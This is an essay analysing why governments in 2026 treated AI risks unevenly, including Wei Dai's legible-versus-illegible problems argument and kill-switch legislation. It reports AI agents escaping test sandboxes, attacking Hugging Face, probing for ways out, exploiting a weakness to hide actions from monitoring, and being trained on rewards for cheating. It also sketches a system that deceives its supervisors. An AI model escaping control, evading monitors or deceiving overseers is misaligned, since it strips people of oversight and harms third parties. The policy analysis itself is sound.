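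Loss of control has identical scores in three rows, but the outcomes range from an omission in Britain to a binding law in California, so the six features cannot explain the difference. Who was writing may explain more. Legislators in California and New York, and the experts who worked for the European Commission, could create a new category as they wrote. Officials who left loss of control out, or gave nobody a task for it, were usually dividing work among existing departments. The legibility explanation may therefore describe administrations better than legislatures, which would make it narrower than the claim this inquiry began with.

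### Officials followed the evidence

Perhaps governments acted on the dangers that somebody had demonstrated. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the sceptic's version of this argument on 14 September 2026, at a Los Angeles conference run by venture capitalists. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, writing that people close to the technology believed it could be fatal to humanity within the decade. Huang praised Coxon for speaking out, according to IBTimes Australia's *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk*, but Business Standard's *I'm telling you, it's a hoax* quotes him calling such predictions "not grounded in science".

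Huang sells the chips that AI companies train on, so a slowdown would cost him money, but his argument still deserves an answer. An engineer can reproduce a software flaw but not a forecast about a system that does not exist yet, so officials with limited time and money have a good reason to begin with the flaw.

The June 2026 order on hacking fits this explanation best, since it came within weeks of the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Biological weapons fit it worst, because official concern came years before the laboratory trial and continued after its disappointing result.

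Control is an awkward case for this explanation too. By late October 2026 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force added control to its subjects that month, as one would expect if officials were following the evidence, but it proposed no rule on it.

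### They chose dangers that came with a remedy

A government gains little from listing a danger it can do nothing about. On this view, officials first looked for tools they could use, then took up the dangers those tools could address. Trump came close to saying this in September, when he promised to look for "BAD" in AI and said that the government could do so "very easily, with our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, also turned to tools he knew, pointing to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

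DNA screening is the best example, since a few companies make the material and can refuse an order. The explanation does worst with loss of control, for which at least one simple remedy was already available. A legislature can require developers to keep a working off switch before anyone knows how to make AI systems trustworthy. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 included this requirement. In Washington, it took an incident to get Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to propose one. They introduced their AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

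Remedies and legibility are usually hard to tell apart, because the office, the list and the legal power that make a risk legible are also much of the remedy. The off switch is a useful test because it is a remedy that no office is responsible for.

### Companies and agencies promoted what suited them

Officials hear about AI mostly from the companies that build it and the security agencies that want to use it. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax"* reports the charge that Anthropic's warnings were more hype. The experts it describes say the warnings served to raise the company's value before it sold shares to the public, to let AI companies regulate themselves, or to hold back challengers such as China. Kornbluh also blames the industry, but she thinks the dangers are real and that companies with far more resources than their regulators were allowed to write their own rules.

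Biology is again the best example, because the heads of three AI companies asked for a DNA screening rule that would cost them little. The June order also fits fairly well, because the NSA gained a leading role and companies won a shorter review period.

The idea that companies choose which risks governments take seriously fits worst with the federal response, in September 2026, to the risk of losing control of AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all called for more government oversight, but the president called the danger a hoax.

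A defender of the explanation can reply that the companies wanted to supervise themselves and succeeded. On 29 September six of them signed a one-page accord with Trump that promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal tests, an outside auditor and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The reply has some force, but there was no federal safety law, so the companies could have gone on supervising themselves without taking the risk of warning the public that their products might kill everybody.

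### Political leaders rejected the danger

Some leaders may have understood the idea that humans could lose control of AI and decided it was false. Trump called Huang while Huang was on stage at the September conference and told the audience over speakerphone, "The whole thing is a hoax." He was responding to an essay Amodei had published that weekend, which urged companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump had already denounced the essay online and called the warnings a scam. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that he puts beating China and protecting the economic gains from AI ahead of answering public concern.

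This explains how Washington responded to the break-in better than legibility does. By then the danger had a victim and a date, so officials who did nothing could hardly claim they had no way to record it. By mid-November the administration had still announced no compulsory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*.

Leaders' denial of the danger cannot be the only reason for the gap, because the gap also appears under leaders who accept the danger. Biden's 2023 order fits the denial explanation worst, because his staff took the danger seriously enough to name it but gave no agency a task devoted to it. British ministers did not reject the danger either, yet the national risk register had no scored entry for it.

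Trump's position was also less absolute than the word "hoax" suggests. In the same call he said that "we have to be a little bit careful", though not to the point of stopping an industry. A month later his officials put model control on their agenda. Under its charter, the force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards, Hindustan Times reports. Its work also covers finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services, biosecurity and water, nearly all of which already have a department or regulator.

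Trump can't explain all of Congress's record either. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and undergo outside audits. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, reminded reporters that Congress had not passed a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

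In October Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrat set to become House speaker, declined to rule out a special committee on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Democrats won both chambers in November, some incoming chairs of existing committees lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdiction. The legibility explanation assumes that a new body takes more effort than an old one, and this lobbying is a small, direct piece of evidence that it does.

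The Senate did make progress that month on one AI problem, the strain that data centres put on electricity supplies. On 9 November senators voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, have the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission protect electricity customers from the costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This harm is easy for a government to see, because it can be metered, it has a known location and a regulator already covers it. But voters were also angry about data centres and passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting them, so the vote could reflect ordinary political pressure as well as legibility.

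### Giving speculative risks little weight may be sound policy

Under all the explanations so far, governments may have made a mistake. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have given the best-known argument that they did not. In a 2025 essay they described AI as a normal technology that will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and leave people time to keep control of it by fairly ordinary means.

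Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when nobody knows whether its true probability is zero and more research or observation could settle the question. Catastrophe from an AI system that pursues the wrong goals is speculative in this sense, but nuclear war is not, because everyone agrees that it could happen. They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, and they distrust remedies such as limiting who may build powerful models, because these concentrate power in a few hands. They prefer measures that would help even if the danger turned out to be imaginary, such as stronger cyber defences and protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to pay for research that would reduce the uncertainty.

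The risk registers fit this view best. British officials had no defensible estimate to enter for the likelihood of loss of control, and RAND's researchers refused to give one for AI.

This explanation fits the aftermath of the break-in worst. The agents' behaviour in July was the kind of evidence that should make a risk less speculative, so the sensible response, on Narayanan and Kapoor's own terms, was to study it. Instead, the government's testing centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing. Kornbluh compares its budget of about $10 million a year with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. There is a good defence for giving a speculative risk little weight, but not for declining to find out whether it is speculative.

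The argument also depends on warnings arriving before a disaster. The events of summer 2026 are mildly encouraging, since agents got loose, people eventually noticed, and the damage was small. But OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' message board two weeks before the attack and let the tests continue.

### Wei Dai's case against solving the visible problems

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argued that leaders who come to see one danger clearly can make matters worse if other dangers stay hidden. Dai uses "legible" in his own sense, for problems that leaders can readily understand.

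Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or let anyone release it, while they can see an unsolved safety problem, but that problems they cannot see do not hold them back. Solving a visible problem therefore brings the release forward, much as making the system more capable does. Researchers then have less time to work on the problems that nobody in charge understands. He concludes that, for someone mainly worried about human extinction, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value.

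Work on an obscure problem does not have this drawback. He thinks explaining the problem until leaders understand it is better still, and almost as good as solving it, because the problem then becomes an obstacle in its own right. He adds that a company is unlikely to adopt the solution to a problem that its leaders do not understand.

When asked for examples, Dai named refusing to help with terrorism, such as making biological weapons, as a legible problem for most AI companies. He was slower to name an illegible one because most readers would not understand it or would dismiss it. One reader, who had spent time the month before thinking about AI and weapons of mass destruction, wrote that the post had slightly reduced how much they cared about protecting against that danger.

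An example with invented dates shows how the argument works. A company wants to release a very capable system with two unsolved problems. Everyone can see that it might help terrorists, but hardly anyone understands that it also deceives its supervisors in subtle ways. Researchers would normally solve the terrorism problem in 2033 and the deception problem in 2036. A donor can pay to have either problem solved two years sooner, or can pay somebody to explain the deception problem to the company's leaders before 2033.

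| What the donor pays for | Terrorism problem solved | Deception problem solved | Company releases the system | Years in use with deception unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2033 | 2036 | 2033 | 3 |
| faster work on terrorism | 2031 | 2036 | 2031 | 5 |
| faster work on deception | 2033 | 2034 | 2033 | 1 |
| explaining deception to the leaders | 2033 | 2036 | 2036 | 0 |

Funding the safeguard against terrorists, the most obviously useful work, gives the worst result in the table. Explaining the deception problem gives the best result because the company then waits three more years, even though the explanation doesn't solve the problem.

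### Objections to Dai's argument

One reader of the post doubted its premise, which they called "the halt assumption". About a week after Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another reader guessed that competition would push leaders to release a system even if somebody showed them a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

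If these readers are right, the example leads to a different conclusion. Suppose a rival's progress makes the company release its system in 2031, regardless of what the researchers have finished. Without the donor, people use the system for two years with the terrorism problem unsolved and for five with the deception problem unsolved. Faster work on the terrorism problem removes those two years, and faster work on the deception problem cuts the five years to three. Explaining deception to the leaders changes nothing unless it also speeds up the research. Solving problems is then the only thing worth paying for, and the visible problems are as good a choice as any.

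Dai replies that his argument still holds if we replace "legible problems" with the problems likely to delay a release. But this narrows his conclusion, because if only a handful of problems ever delay a release, the argument doesn't apply to most safety work.

Another objection is that work on visible problems may help researchers solve harder ones later. Dai attributes this view to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who by late 2026 sat on OpenAI's board. Christiano worked on training models with people's ratings of their answers, which addresses the fairly legible problem of making current models behave. As Dai restates the view, that work builds knowledge researchers will need to align systems more capable than their supervisors.

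In the example with invented dates, solving the terrorism problem two years sooner might teach researchers enough to solve the deception problem three years sooner, in 2033. The company would then release in 2031, and the deception problem would stay open for two years after the release instead of three. Work on a visible problem therefore helps if it speeds up the solution to the hidden problem by more than it speeds up the release. Nobody can measure either quantity in advance, so the two men's disagreement is largely about how research on different problems connects. Dai would also ask Christiano whether there are still more obscure problems that would be safer to work on. One commenter on the post went further than Dai and thought that training on people's ratings had made the obscure problems worse.

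A third difficulty is that Dai writes about release, but a system can do harm before it is released. A company was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so leaders would not have prevented the attack by refusing to release the model until it was safe.

### What companies and governments stopped in 2026

Events in 2026 offer a rough test of the halt assumption, because leaders had already seen agents escape and so knew about the problem. After a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access in September, OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

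During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, which let them reach the live internet and communicate with one another across barriers. The company fixed what they found, tightened its network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

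These repairs closed ways out, but why agents look for them is a separate problem. In July, the reason had much to do with training that rewarded cheating, and neither news report mentions a change to that training as a condition for restarting. If no such change was required, the episode closely fits Dai's argument. The company treated the visible problem as an obstacle, solved it and resumed work, though the less visible problem might have been a reason to delay.

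The pause also shows the limits of the assumption. It lasted only eleven days, and leaders who openly described the wider danger did not pause because of it. Christiano warned in November of "a meaningful risk" that AI would take over within six to 12 months, and Kornbluh also quotes Meta's chief AI officer as finding it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI systems that improve themselves without limits. Anthropic warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Lawyers write such warnings to cover whatever might go wrong, so this one is not a plan to deploy such models, but it is still an odd thing for a company to print if its leaders would hold back every model they could not verify.

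Companies seem to stop for faults that engineers can name and repair. The general danger of losing control is now quite legible to company leaders, in Dai's sense, but judging by 2026 it slows them very little. Huang told the September conference that AI companies could pause on their own if they felt out of control. OpenAI did so, and it also decided for itself when to restart.

Government leaders had the same information and stopped less. Their main compulsory halt came in June, when export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models that were very good at hacking. After the break-in they obtained the September accord, which has no legal force. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), legislators in early December still had not agreed on what a federal safety law should contain, although 64 per cent of Americans in a September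 poll thought AI was developing too fast. States did more. Besides the laws in California and New York, Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and Connecticut has a narrower law on internal reporting and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new requirements. Dai's argument requires policymakers to halt a release while a problem remains open, and none of these measures does that.

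Five days after his post, Dai wrote in a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), that it might do more good to persuade decision-makers that there are probably important problems they cannot see, and that it is very risky to make decisions about AI based only on the visible ones. British planners already accept something like this for pandemics, since their register includes a disease that nobody has identified. A similar entry for AI could be added without anyone first explaining the obscure problem.

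### A kill switch that would miss the break-in

A danger that becomes legible can still be badly simplified, which was Scott's main worry about official records. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would cover an AI system only if training it used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices and an operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

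These are specific powers that no federal body has now. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, and the agents were using a model that OpenAI had not released. On a plain reading, the bill would not have applied to the attack that prompted it.

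The reason for the exclusion is that testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report every result might run fewer tests. Legislators could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test but require reporting once an agent reaches somebody else's computer.

The price and revenue figures are harder to defend as measures of control. They show the size of a business, as the foresters' tables showed the amount of timber, but a model that has earned nothing can still escape. An official with only the department's records would see the large commercial systems and their certified off switches, but nothing from the laboratories where the summer's trouble began.

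The same difficulty applies to the switch. An expert report that Newsom commissioned would make companies prove that their shutdown key works, according to Kornbluh. A company can do that with a model that runs on its own machines and doesn't try to avoid being stopped. The test would be worth having, and an inspector could easily confirm that a company had passed it, but it would not show whether the key still worked on a model that had copied itself to somebody else's servers.
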